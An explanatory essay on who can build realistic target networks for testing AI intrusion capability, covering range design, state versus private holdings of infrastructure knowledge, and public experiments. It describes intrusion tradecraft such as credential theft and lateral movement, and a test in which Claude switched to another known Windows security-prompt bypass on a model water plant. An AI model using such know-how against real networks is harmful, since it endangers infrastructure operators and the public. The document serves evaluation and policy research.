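# Whether only governments can build realistic target networks for testing AI intrusion

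## What a target network is, and why some say only a state can build a realistic one

Developers of large AI models and the public bodies that check them want to know whether a model could break into a computer network without human help. Testing this on a stranger's live network would be a crime, and testing it on one's own could shut down the business, so testers build a separate network. This *target network* is the set of machines, software, accounts and connections that the testers tell the model to attack. Its *fidelity* is how closely it matches the real network it stands for. Testers have to judge fidelity feature by feature, because a copy can run exactly the same software as a real firm but have no staff opening emails.

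Some argue that only a state can build a target network realistic enough to trust, because only a state has faithful copies of power grids and water systems, classified computers to test against, and inside knowledge of how hostile intelligence services work. If they are right, a company or nonprofit that wants to be an *evaluator* (an organisation that tests models) is wasting its money on anything beyond simple exercises. Two state evaluators come up often in this debate: the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body within the US Department of Commerce.

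### An intrusion in a small office

In a simple example, an office has a laptop, a file server, and an administrator's account that can log in to both. An attacker emails the laptop's user a malicious attachment. The user opens it, and the attacker can now run commands on the laptop. That access is a *foothold*. By itself it gives the attacker little, because the laptop's user isn't allowed to open the payroll folder on the server. But the administrator logged in to the laptop last week to fix a printer, and the laptop still has that login in memory. The attacker copies the login, uses it to enter the file server as the administrator, and takes the payroll folder. Going from one compromised machine or account to others in the same network is called *lateral movement*. The whole sequence, from the email to the theft, is an intrusion.

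The example is simple but realistic. Commenting on guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, Grooten (2018) wrote in *NCSC gives important advice on lateral movement* that firewalls and email filters stop most attacks at the edge, but that many networks resemble open-plan offices on the inside. *Detecting the Misuse of Administrative Credentials* (2017), from New Zealand's centre of the same name, reports that attackers sought and used administrators' logins in almost all the sophisticated intrusions the centre dealt with. Attackers were also moving from malicious software to the ordinary remote-access tools that employees use. Such habits are part of an attacker's *tradecraft*, which covers their tools, the order of their steps and their ways of staying unnoticed.

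An easy way to test whether a model could do all this is to cut the intrusion into pieces and turn each piece into a *capture-the-flag task* (CTF). This is a short hacking exercise, usually on one or a few machines, that the player solves by finding a hidden string. One task might give the model the laptop's memory and hide the string behind the administrator's password. Another might give it a file server with a known flaw. A model could solve every one of these and still fail in the office, where nobody tells it that the memory holds a password, that the password works on the server, or that the server is worth entering. Even being given an exercise is a large hint, because the player then knows there is something to find.

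Testing the whole chain also magnifies small differences in reliability that would barely show in separate exercises. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network from AISI with 32 steps in nine milestones, which run from reconnaissance through credential theft and lateral movement to the removal of data from a protected database. A model that managed each step 95% of the time, with no second tries, would complete all 32 in about one run out of five (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). At 99% per step, it would finish nearly three runs in four. Real runs don't follow this formula, because models get second tries and some steps are much harder than others. How many tries they get depends on the *token budget*, the amount of text a model may read and write in one run (a token is a word or a piece of one). Testers have set it as high as 100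 million tokens for The Last Ones.

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCyberRange*, give some evidence that finding a way through the network is a good part of the problem. Their group at Fudan University built eight enterprise-like networks with 156 internal machines, plus a separate set of 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. In the hardest version of the network tasks, the model gets only the address of the entry machine. Easier versions add a map of the network, then the specific known flaws and some hints. The best of six systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in the company's Codex coding tool, solved 31.7% of the network tasks, and 46.3% with more concrete hints. On the web applications, it went from 16.1% to 33.0%. Hints helped a lot, but more than half the tasks stayed unsolved even with them, so knowing where to go was not the only obstacle. The scores date from June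 2026 and stronger models have come out since, so the gap between hinted and unhinted runs is more useful here than the scores themselves.

### The range and the copy

A *cyber range* is a controlled platform that hosts one or more target networks, keeps attacks from leaking out, and can reset the networks between runs. *What is a cyber range?*, an introduction by Finio and Downie for IBM, describes it in layers. At the bottom are servers, storage and network equipment. Above them, software splits the equipment into virtual machines, and an orchestration layer coordinates the parts. The simulated office is a separate layer, called the "target infrastructure".

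The European Cyber Security Organisation makes the same distinction in a definition that CYBER RANGES's *Glossary* quotes. The range is the platform, and it runs a "simulation environment", which represents an organisation's systems, its users and their activities. Much of the argument about states depends on this distinction, because one party can own the platform while another supplies the simulation environment.

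A range can include real hardware alongside simulated web pages and email, according to NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US standards agency. Real hardware matters most for *operational technology* (OT), the computers that run physical processes such as power distribution, water treatment or manufacturing. An otherwise virtual network with physical controllers or devices wired into it is called a *hardware-in-the-loop* set-up.

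Designers make two choices whether the network imitates an office or a power station. The first is whether to include a *planted route*, a chain of weaknesses that guarantees a solution exists. They normally do, and in the office example it is the login left behind after the printer repair. The second is whether to make the network a *defended range*, which has working detection tools and, in its fullest form, people or software that respond to the attacker. Liu and colleagues put decoy machines and host defences into some of their networks, and the models they tested often fell for the decoys.

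### The argument in premises

Written out, the case for states goes like this:

1. Faithful copies of critical infrastructure, classified systems, and real adversaries' tradecraft are each available only to states.
2. A realistic test of AI intrusion needs them.
3. Therefore only states can build realistic tests.

The conclusion follows if both premises hold without exception. But each premise is ambiguous, and the reading that makes it plausible is weaker than the one the conclusion requires.

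Not every realistic test needs these things. The office needs none of them, since anyone can buy the laptop, the server and the software that manages the accounts, and the planted route imitates a habit that a government agency described in a public notice nine years ago. For testing whether a model could rob a mid-sized firm, a network of ordinary commercial products can in principle be made as realistic as anyone likes. A test of whether a model could shut down a particular power station or get into a defence ministry is much more likely to need these things. The claim that only states can build realistic tests requires every realistic test to need them.

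"Available only to states" is also ambiguous. It can mean that only states hold the material, or that nobody else can ever use it. States lend plenty of what they hold to contractors under conditions. The argument depends on the second meaning, but the evidence people offer for it usually supports the first.

Part of the confusion is that "having what it takes" to build a target network means having several different things. A builder who has all of them for an office network can have some without the others for a water treatment plant.

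Building a realistic target network requires knowing what the real system looks like. The plant's engineers know which controller opens which valve, and the manufacturer knows how the controller responds to malformed input. A ministry may have to ask them for both. But it could easily know more than they do about a hostile intelligence service's unpublished methods.

States buy the skill to build a copy of a network from private firms. *Estonian firm develops virtual 'shooting range' to test cyber defenses* (Adamowski, 2023) reports that CybExer Technologies, a private Estonian firm that builds cyber ranges, works with the Estonian Defence Forces and the militaries of several other European countries, including Ukraine's. Firms have also begun selling ranges for AI, such as the Cloud Range product described in *Cloud Range launches AI readiness framework for firms* (Lagonsin, 2026). These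 examples show that armies with full legal power to build their own copies have gone to a private supplier, though they don't prove that the copies are good.

*Having legal authority to use secret material.* If the plant's drawings are classified, only the state can decide who may see them, but it can give a company permission. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to deploy its models inside the US Defense Department's classified network, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026). This suggests that the state is willing to let companies do some classified work, though running a model on a secret network is very different from receiving the network's plans.

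Owning a target network determines who controls access to it and who can repeat the test next year. It doesn't affect how realistic the network is, since someone who owns the racks and virtualisation software may not know how a water plant works.

### A strong claim and a weak one

People use the same slogan for two different claims. The strong claim is that only a state can build a realistic target network. The weak claim is that some target networks need a state's help, in the form of drawings, clearances, intelligence or a secure building.

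A single realistic network built by a private or academic team would disprove the strong claim. The weak claim could still be true however many such networks existed, since it concerns only the networks that these teams can't build alone. If the strong claim is true, buyers outside government should stop commissioning these tests, but if only the weak claim is true, they should work out which parts of their particular test are secret and ask a state for those.

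People who believe only a state can build a realistic target network can always object that a particular private network isn't realistic. Sometimes they will be right, but they need to name the missing feature and explain why a model's result would change if it were there. If their only reason is that the network contains nothing classified, they are assuming what they were supposed to prove.

### Who says what

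Hardly anyone says outright that only a state can build a realistic target network. Rishi Sunak came close in October 2023, when he was British prime minister. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) argued that AI companies should not be left to check their own work, partly because "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security". He was talking about assessing risk in general and did not mention test networks. He also used the speech to announce a state testing institute, now AISI, so he had a reason to say that others could not do the job.

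The American statements came close together in the spring of 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an order telling agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). A *classified benchmark* is a set of tests whose content, thresholds or results are state secrets. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the order on LinkedIn. His post circulates second-hand. asapdba's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models* (2026), on a database specialist's blog, has the fullest wording. The blog's text looks like a copy of a news story from IBM Think, which The American Bazaar credits in its own account of the reactions.

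In that wording, Lehane credited the US government with a unique view of security threats and of risks to critical infrastructure, and with "access to classified systems the private sector does not possess". People who want to keep testing inside government could quote that line, but the next sentence supports them less. In it, Lehane said that AI companies contribute an understanding of the models and of how to test and safeguard them. Lehane was making the weak claim, describing a partnership in which the state holds the secrets and the companies know how to test.

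OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a formal policy paper published the same day, is a firmer source and supports the same conclusion. In it, the company wrote that the federal government has "unique capabilities that no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence and secure computing environments. Yet it also asked for certified outside assessors and argued against "a single institutional gatekeeper". OpenAI urged the government to give CAISI, its civilian tester, access to classified computing, and to direct the security agencies to lend CAISI people and data. This request is especially awkward for the strong claim, because if CAISI needs all that, being part of a state does not by itself provide what the argument says states have.

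In a piece on state and federal legislation, OpenAI used a similar phrase that is easy to misread. It wrote that testing the most advanced systems takes access "that no state can fully replicate". "State" here means a US state such as California or New York, which OpenAI was comparing with the federal government.

OpenAI had a stake in this question. Its policy paper asked Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks, and proposed that CAISI recommend fixes without any power to block a release. A critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), noted that the company had worked out the override in far more detail than the measurement methods or the assessor institutions. OpenAI also preferred that CAISI be in charge, whereas the White House had picked the National Security Agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy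 paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). Lehane has kept the same position on outsiders since then. In September, his *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for mandatory national rules and backed a California bill to designate qualified independent assessors.

Microsoft makes a slightly stronger claim. Testing for national security risks "necessarily must be a collaborative endeavor with governments", said Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, and the same sentence appears in Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. The company argues that CAISI, AISI and their partner agencies "uniquely" hold the expertise. Taken literally, that is a sweeping claim about knowledge, but "collaborative" weakens it by implying that the other side also has something to contribute. Microsoft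 published the post to announce its own testing agreements with both institutes. CAISI signed its agreement on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Because its models are about to be tested, Microsoft has good reason to praise the institutes and describe the testing as a joint project.

Scale AI, which sells evaluations, argues in *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) that third-party evaluators should design, build and run the tests, while agencies decide which risks matter and interpret the results. The company acknowledges that agencies have expertise no outside evaluator can match, and says that a cybersecurity benchmark needs people who understand offensive operations. It reports having divided the work this way with CAISI since February 2025. The proposal would send business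 to firms like Scale, and the post ends with an invitation to contact its sales team. Still, if its description of that arrangement is accurate, a government body with access to state expertise has already chosen to let a private company build its benchmarks.

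## Specifying the realism a test needs

Whoever builds a target network, the buyer first has to specify which features of real networks matter for the question being tested. "Make it realistic" is too vague to be a useful instruction. A builder could spend the whole budget on a working water pump and produce a worse test of office break-ins than ten virtual machines with realistically careless passwords would provide.

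*Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026), by Pramadi, Spyridopoulos and Kumar of Cardiff University, shows how the realism a test network needs depends on its purpose. The researchers wanted to study how an attacker gets from the office side of a firm to its machinery. They wrote that real devices would have been best for detecting attacks from odd readings in the machinery. They didn't need real devices to follow an attacker's movements, so they connected a commercial factory simulator to an open-source controller. The resulting network is realistic enough for that purpose but inadequate for detecting attacks from machinery readings. They also warned that an oversimplified process can hide interactions that matter, so testers need to justify the features they leave out.

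### What AISI couldn't find in 2025

In early 2025 AISI was moving from CTFs to cyber ranges. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about that work, Ghanem (2025) described the CTFs' faults. Nearly all the CTFs ran on Linux servers. A typical one was a handful of containers (lightweight packages that each run a program in isolation) on a flat network, where every machine can see every other, so a quick scan revealed the whole network. Few had red herrings or monitoring that a model would have to avoid. Ghanem thought testers could have fixed any of these faults. They came mostly from habit, since competition organisers write for human players, who don't enjoy the dull searching that real intrusions involve.

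AISI also looked at existing ranges and found none that fully met its needs. Most were built to train people, and such ranges tend to demonstrate one weakness and leave little else to try. Others suited the reinforcement-learning systems of the early 2020s, which learned by trial and error and had different limits from today's models. Tools that generate ranges automatically could vary the weaknesses but struggled to produce a coherent network, in which a document on one machine might reveal something about another.

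AISI decided to build from scratch. Its team ran ordinary virtual machines on powerful dedicated servers, which let them install Windows, add monitoring and control every connection. They had considered extending their container set-up but rejected the idea because the extended version would still have worked poorly with anything other than Linux.

Ghanem attributed the shortage to a lack of available skilled labour. The people who can build a good replica of a corporate network are busy defending the real ones, which Ghanem thought was probably a good thing. Even companies seldom keep a good copy of their own network, because the engineers who would maintain it would rather spend the time making the original safer. This was a personal theory, and it was about corporate networks more than power stations. But it matters most for the argument about states, because a government body was explaining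 why it couldn't find good ranges, and secrecy wasn't among the reasons. Building a range still takes a lot of skilled labour. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that investigate break-ins, describes a twelve-stage process for building each range, with human experts auditing the key steps.

### Nine features and what a test loses without them

The first thing to specify is the network's layout. Organisations separate the parts of their networks so that a receptionist's laptop, for example, can't contact the payroll database. On a flat network, where any machine can contact any other, a model never has to work out which machine leads to which, and the test loses much of what makes lateral movement hard. Liu and colleagues restricted the connections in their networks for this reason. Separation can have a large effect on the result. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez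 and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attack a network of 30 machines with no defenders. It took all 20 flags on the web servers and employees' machines but none of the 10 on the databases, because it never found the way into that part of the network. On a flat network it would probably have tried for all 30.

A network that runs only one operating system, usually Linux, leaves out most of what an office uses. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) describes the central directory, a service that every machine consults to check who a user is and what they may do. Anyone who controls the directory controls nearly everything else, and most organisations use Microsoft's, so a test without Windows can't show whether a model would identify the most valuable target.

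Software versions determine which known flaws are still open. On the 30-machine network, Opus 4.6 got into the web servers and then tried to exploit two known flaws to gain full control. Both attempts failed because the servers were patched, and it had to guess a default password instead. Software older than what real networks run makes a model look stronger than it is, and software that is too new makes it look weaker. *FrontierCyber*, from the security company Irregular, handles this by using real systems, such as a physical phone or a deployed service, in their real configurations, and it gives every run the same starting point and objective.

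A test network needs the mistakes real administrators make, as well as the right software versions. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used a commercial range modelled on a technology company, where the same model took over 11 of the 13 machines it found without exploiting any software flaws. Every step relied on default or reused passwords and on legitimate administration tools. A copy with identical software but no misconfigurations would have blocked that route, and the testers would have overestimated the security of ordinary firms.

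Accounts and documents hold the clues that connect one machine to the next. On a second commercial range, the model's biggest breakthrough was cracking an administrator's password that worked on six machines it hadn't been able to enter. If a network has no shared accounts, old emails or notes about other systems, the model can only scan and guess, and the test provides little evidence of whether it can interpret its surroundings. The details also have to change between runs. In *StealthCup* (2025), human teams compete to attack an office-and-factory network without being noticed. The passwords change after every reset, but the routes stay the same so that scores are comparable.

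Ordinary user activity is the easiest feature for builders to skip. At the time of Ghanem's talk, AISI's ranges began with a foothold and didn't test whether a model could exploit the people on the network, which was reasonable for the question AISI was asking. But without users, nobody opens a malicious attachment, and an intruder is easy to spot because there is no normal activity to hide in. Defenders can also cheat by blocking connections that real users would need. In the experiments of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the best AI defenders cut the attacker from 20 flags to zero on the 30-machine network, but they did it by making every server unreachable, which would be an outage in a real company. Boboila and colleagues do deduct points when a defender disrupts machines that the attacker hasn't touched, though the deduction can't exceed 20% of the score.

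Existing simulated users aren't very good. *ACTING* (2026), which describes a platform for linking ranges, has a simulator in which the organisers set the number of users, their roles and the time of each action before an exercise starts. That is enough to have a simulated user open an attachment at a set time. For background noise, *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (2026) recommends activity that doesn't repeat exactly.

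In *PHASE*, Lamp, Hiser and colleagues (2025) measured how closely simulated users resemble real ones in network traffic. They trained a classifier on three terms of university traffic to tell people's computers from printers, thermostats and servers, then ran it on traffic from a widely used tool for simulating users. Scores above 0.5 counted as likely human, and the tool averaged between 0.24 and 0.31. Giving the simulated users occasional hour-long breaks raised the scores. The simulated users ran on Linux servers with the Windows tasks removed, which may explain some of the poor result. The classifier also relies on the data a network sensor would collect, so a detection tool might pick up the same flaws, but an AI model reading files on a laptop may never detect them.

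Irrelevant machines cost little to add to a test network, and without them a model can assume that whatever it finds is worth attacking. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues added services with no weaknesses. Such dead ends also make a test more realistic, because real attackers lose time and set off alarms searching them. Ghanem expected this tedious searching to be one of the more useful ways to compare models with people.

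Detection and response can change the result more than anything else on the list. Across their networks, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the attacker's success fell from 41–100% without defenders to 0–55% with them. On the technology company's network, the time to a full takeover of the central directory tripled from about four hours to twelve. But the success ranges overstate the defenders' effect. With a defender on only one of the 30 machines, the attacker still took 18 to 21 flags, about as many as with no defender.

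Their best result, zero machines lost on a network modelled on two critical organisations, also calls for caution. The undefended takeover took about 48 hours over several sessions, but the testers stopped the defended runs after less than seven. In one of those runs the defender put its firewall rules on the wrong machine, and strong passwords provided most of the protection. Some of the authors work for the company that supplied the network. Even so, a test without defenders gives no evidence of whether a model would go unnoticed. *StealthCup* takes an easy middle course by using detection tools that raise alarms but don't block anything, so the organisers can tell who would have been noticed without stopping the run.

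The last feature is the physical process, meaning the pumps, valves or breakers that the computers control. A test without it can show whether a model reached the control system, which is enough for many questions, but not what the model could do there.

A builder can reproduce some of the nine features more faithfully than others. They can imitate a network entirely in software (simulation) or run the real operating systems and applications (emulation). Boboila and colleagues argue against pure simulation because, unlike on a real network, commands always work and the state of every machine is visible. Emulation costs more. CybExer's *Cyber Range Specs* (2026), a buyer's guide from the Estonian range builder, notes that most corporate and government ranges mix the two, emulating the systems that matter most and simulating the rest.

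### Who holds the knowledge

Much of the knowledge behind these features is public. Pramadi et al. and Boboila et al. both based their network layouts on the international standard IEC 62443 and NIST's guide SP 800-82. The NIST guide is the US government's advice on how to separate office networks from machinery, and anyone can download it. The Cardiff team used mostly open-source software and published their configuration files.

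Other knowledge can be bought. On its sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, the security firm SpecterOps advertises ranges built from attack routes that its staff have used in clients' networks, and calls them its "greatest hits". This is a marketing claim, but AISI, a customer, thanks the firm on the same page for designing and building ranges for its research. Buyers still need to know what to ask for. *Towards Automated Cyber Range Design* (2023) complained that range design relied on rules of thumb and that customers passively accepted whatever vendors offered.

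Using a ready-made network can cause problems. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used ready-made training labs, they couldn't read the machines' logs or add defenders. Technical failures ended eight of ten runs with one model, and the researchers had to discard part of another run's score because the model had found published solutions online. A contract should at least give the buyer the right to inspect and change the network.

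The operator of a system knows how it differs from a standard setup. AISI spent two weeks having models look for misconfigurations in a staging version of its own research platform (a copy for trying out changes), and they found several real ones. No outside builder could have planted those weaknesses, because nobody knew about them. AISI is a government body, but any company with a cloud platform could supply a similar copy. CybExer says it has built replicas of the infrastructure of energy operators, including Eesti Energia and Neste, for their staff to train on.

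That leaves what only states hold, such as classified designs and unpublished intelligence.

### A specification for a water utility

Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a model could get from an office laptop to the control system of a mid-sized water utility without human help. The model starts with an ordinary employee's login and succeeds if it can send a command to a water tank's controller. For each entry, the table names the most accessible person or organization whose knowledge would be good enough for this question.

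| Feature | What the network needs | Holder | Where a builder would get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and separation | An office network and a control network with one gateway between them | Public | Published standards |
| Layout and separation | Links that staff or suppliers have added outside the official plan | Operator | A survey of the utility's network |
| Operating systems | Windows in the office under a central directory, Linux on the gateway | Public | Product documentation |
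| Software versions, office | Common business software with an ordinary patching delay | Public | Vendors' release notes |
| Software versions, control side | The mix that the utility really runs, old versions included | Operator | The equipment inventory |
| Misconfigurations | Weaknesses that professional testers keep finding in similar firms | For sale | A security firm |
| Misconfigurations | Weaknesses from unpublished intrusions at utilities | State | An intelligence or security agency |
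| Accounts | Who may log in where, especially staff who work on both networks | Operator | The utility's access records |
| Documents | Emails, notes and maintenance records that agree with one another | For sale | An experienced range builder |
| User activity | Simulated staff with roles, working hours and breaks | Public | Open tools and published research |
| Irrelevant machines | Printers, cameras and well-kept servers that lead nowhere | Public | Ordinary product lists |
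| Detection | Working monitoring in the office and at the gateway | Public | Open-source security tools |
| Response | A small team, or software standing in for one, that reacts as a utility's contractor would | For sale | A firm that monitors networks for clients |
| Physical process | A commercial controller connected to a simulated tank | For sale | The manufacturer and a systems integrator |

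Six of the fourteen entries are public, four are for sale, three belong to the operator and one belongs to a state. This sorting is the author's illustration, and someone else could divide the entries differently and get other totals. The entries also don't matter equally. One forgotten link between the office and the pumps could determine the test's result, and only the operator can find out whether it exists.

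The operator's three entries are separate from the state's, even though many water utilities are public bodies, because a utility, public or private, knows about its pumps from running them. To get this information, a builder needs the utility's cooperation, which may be hard to obtain, but doesn't need government secrets.

A different question would also change the table. To test whether a model could make the water unsafe, the builder would need the plant's control logic and safety cut-offs, so the entry in the last row would change from "for sale" to the operator. If the buyer cared only about theft of customer records, the builder could leave out the tank and most of the control network.

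One of the two ranges that Boboila and colleagues used already meets much of this specification. It has 54 office machines, 14 subnetworks and a Siemens controller running a water tank. Starting from an ordinary user's account, a scripted attacker reached the controller and drained the tank when nobody defended the network, but a set of automatic rules stopped it. The network can therefore support a complete attack from office to tank, though the attacker followed a fixed plan, so the result is not evidence of what a model could work out by itself.

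A builder can fill every entry except the state's by asking the utility or hiring someone. The test can still run without that entry, but its planted weaknesses would then come from intrusions that are public or known to private firms, and nobody outside government could say how much those differ from the secret ones.

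## Copying power, water and other infrastructure

The operator of a power or water plant holds its network diagrams and controller settings, and the operator is often not the government. This weakens the argument that only governments can build realistic target networks, which starts from the claim that only they have faithful copies of power grids and water systems.

### Who holds the drawings

Private companies own and run much of America's critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Tom Fanning, former head of the electricity company Southern Company, put the private share at roughly 85% or more, MeriTalk reported. People often quote that number, but Fanning gave it in a remark on a conference panel, so "much" is safer. In Britain, the private sector owns and operates most critical infrastructure, according to the UK Parliament's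 page on an older committee inquiry.

The US has over 153,000 drinking water systems and 16,500 wastewater systems, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Hinchman 2026), testimony from the US government's auditor. OpenEI's *Increasing Robustness and Resilience of Water Delivery Infrastructure* describes many water systems as small, publicly owned and short of money. But the public owner is usually a town or local district, not the national government.

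The town may not have good records of its own equipment. Hinchman described staff shortages, old control equipment that is hard to update, and utilities that hadn't changed default passwords. A builder who wants to copy such a place may have to send someone to list the equipment in person.

A government can try to make operators hand over what they know, but its powers over American water utilities are weak. Their cybersecurity work is voluntary. The Environmental Protection Agency, the lead agency for water, found that wastewater systems and some drinking water systems don't have to assess their cyber risks, and that its legal authority to change this is limited. If the agency can't demand a risk assessment, it is unlikely to get a full set of controller settings.

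A government could also act as a broker, giving companies a safe way to share secrets. From 2006, the US had a legal framework for confidential talks between companies and agencies, but the Department of Homeland Security ended it in March 2025. The Congressional Research Service noted press reports in early 2026 that officials were considering a replacement. The department's budget request for 2027 would cut one of the main programmes for working with operators by about 65%, according to Hinchman.

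Britain may be moving the other way. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) list a clause on powers to require information. The government was still amending the bill in October 2026, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. But regulators normally collect such information to check an operator's security, so using it to build a copy for an AI model to attack would probably need the operator's agreement or a further legal basis.

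### Seeing across operators

The case for a government advantage is stronger when the question involves many operators. A water company knows which substation feeds its pumps, but it may not know what else would fail if that substation went down. The electricity company knows which other customers are on the line but not how long each can manage on backup power. Hospitals need water to treat patients, and power stations need it for steam and cooling, so a failure in either the power or water supply can cause a failure in the other. Someone with data from all these operators can trace the whole chain. US Energy Department officials say AI is helping them model such dependencies, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026).

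Collecting the data has not gone well. The Congressional Research Service reports that the National Asset Database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and that these included petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco had listed its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York had listed subway stations individually.

Congress then required a separate classified list of the assets whose loss would be catastrophic. By May 2021 the list had 1,404 entries, 88 of them in the top category. Some American states declined to contribute, and several said they lacked the expertise to model complex systems well enough to predict the effects of a failure. Officials and others who dealt with the list told auditors it was of little use.

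Agencies make more use of a mapping database with hundreds of layers, on subjects ranging from water systems to truck-driving schools. Outsiders could see part of it until 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security closed the public version. The government therefore has data that private builders can't easily get, but most of it only records what exists and where. It could help a builder choose a substation to copy, but would be much less useful for building the replica.

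Most tests of AI intrusion don't need cross-operator data. A test can measure whether a model gets from an office laptop to a substation's controls, and analysts can work out afterwards, without the model, how many towns would lose power. The data matters during the run if the model has to choose the most damaging target, or if its route crosses from one company to another, for example through a maintenance contractor that both use.

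### Idaho's grid and the smaller models

Governments can also pay for equipment on a scale that few others would consider. The best example is the test grid at Idaho National Laboratory's 890-square-mile desert site. It took almost ten years and nearly $40 million, according to the lab's *A decade in the making, Idaho researchers unveil enhanced electric power grid* (2022). The grid opened with 16 miles of transmission line, up to 32 miles of distribution line that crews can rearrange, and its own command centre, from which staff can isolate a section for dangerous experiments.

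Some of the published figures differ. Idaho National Laboratory's *Critical Infrastructure Test Range Complex (CITRC)* (2026) lists the same 16 miles of transmission line as the earlier release, but only 5 miles of dedicated distribution line and a top voltage of 345 kilovolts instead of 138. Anyone planning a test there should ask what is available now.

Researchers can run destructive experiments on full-size equipment. E&E News' *Cyberdefenses put to test at computer speed* describes the 2007 "Aurora" test, in which engineers at the Idaho site hacked into a generator's controls and made the generator connect to the grid out of sync, which blew it up. Some people would have doubted a simulation, even though one could have predicted the same result.

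The government owns the Idaho grid, but companies and universities can use it. A private contractor, Battelle Energy Alliance, manages the laboratory, and local engineering firms helped build the grid. There is no public record of a frontier model attacking it. Huffman (2025) describes an AI testing programme at the laboratory, but that programme covers the risks of AI that helps utilities run their power grids.

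Idaho National Laboratory also has smaller facilities. Its *Operational Technology Cybersecurity* describes an 80,000-square-foot centre whose Controls Laboratory lets government and industry users attack model pipelines, power lines and building systems, some of them remotely. Staff can put a simulated corporate network in front of the control equipment, which an office-to-plant test needs.

Some of the most relevant models belong to a federal collection called the Control Environment Laboratory Resource. Ocean Science & Technology's *New Cybersecurity Platform to Protect U.S. Harbors* lists five at Idaho National Laboratory: two kinds of electrical substation, a building management system, a chemical process and a gas pipeline. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in Washington State, has models of a dam, a freight railway, a water treatment plant and a wastewater plant, and has since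 added a seaport.

The water plant is a scale model with real pumps, valves, tanks and controllers, and its tanks can overflow. It uses air in place of ozone, and LEDs in place of the ultraviolet lamps that disinfect water in a real plant. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory says the control equipment is typical of American plants. The model is therefore a reasonable copy of a kind of plant, rather than of a particular one. The same is true of Idaho's grid, which its designers meant to represent the range of arrangements found across the country.

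### When Claude attacked the model water plant

The water plant is also the clearest public case of a frontier model attacking a government's replica of infrastructure. In summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory connected Claude Sonnet 4, then a current Anthropic model, to a system called ALOHA, which turns a plain-English description of an attack into commands and runs them. ALOHA rebuilt an attack of more than 100 steps in three hours, according to the laboratory's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). The laboratory estimated that this would normally take weeks.

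During one run, a tool the researchers had supplied for bypassing a Windows security prompt failed, and Claude switched to another known method. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* presents this as a sign of resourcefulness. Anthropic also wrote that the laboratory's environment was more realistic than anything an AI company would have had, and that "neither party could have done this kind of experimentation without the other".

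This is good evidence that some target networks need a state's help, but poor evidence that only governments can build realistic ones. Anthropic was describing a partnership it wanted to promote, and it was talking about what an AI company had available, not what one could buy or build. The experiment also didn't test unaided intrusion, because people told the model which attack to carry out and gave it tools. Neither organisation published a success rate over repeated runs or said what happened to the water.

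### A replica town, and ranges for other purposes

The FBI's Kinetic Cyber Range in Huntsville, Alabama, is closer to what people imagine a government replica to be. It is a 22,000-square-foot imitation town with houses, a hospital, a petrol station and a power company, according to *Inside the FBI’s Massive Kinetic Cyber Range in Huntsville*, the bureau's own account, republished by HSToday. Its data centre has over 200 Windows and Linux servers. More than 1,400 students have trained there since February 2025.

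The FBI's fake town in Alabama trains investigators. Students practise searching a house full of connected devices, or dealing with ransomware at a hospital while actors play worried staff. None of the systems connects to the outside world, according to TechSpot's *The FBI built a fake town in Alabama to study and simulate* (2026). The FBI isn't known to have let an AI model attack the town, and the isolation would complicate an attempt, since frontier models normally run in their developers' data centres. Much of the technology there is ordinary office technology, such as email, firewalls and Microsoft's central directory. A private builder would find it harder to match the FBI's case files, which supply the scenarios.

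Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built its range to compare security products that use machine learning. In one government competition, staff ran products against about 100,000 samples of malicious software. In another, the products had to spot intrusions of varying stealth in the traffic of a busy business network. The staff automated the attacks so that every product faced the same ones, and worked to remove accidental clues that would have given the attacks away. Evaluators of AI attackers could adopt both practices. But the AI in these competitions was defending, the network was a business network, and no frontier model is known to have attacked it.

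Newer projects come closer. In July 2026 the Energy Department and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory announced Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and AI agents in power systems and operational technology (OT) (Department of Energy, *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*, 2026). Stormbreaker could be meant for models that run or defend equipment as well as models that attack it, so it doesn't yet count as a second case like the water plant. NLR, a federal energy laboratory in Colorado, is developing an AI tool that tests OT environments by attacking them autonomously. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* describes work on emulated testbeds for AI-enabled attacks on the grid.

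Government facilities still have gaps. According to the water paper on OpenEI, which describes a test bed in Idaho for decontamination and equipment failures, there is no large-scale OT test environment for water, and current methods rely on emulation.

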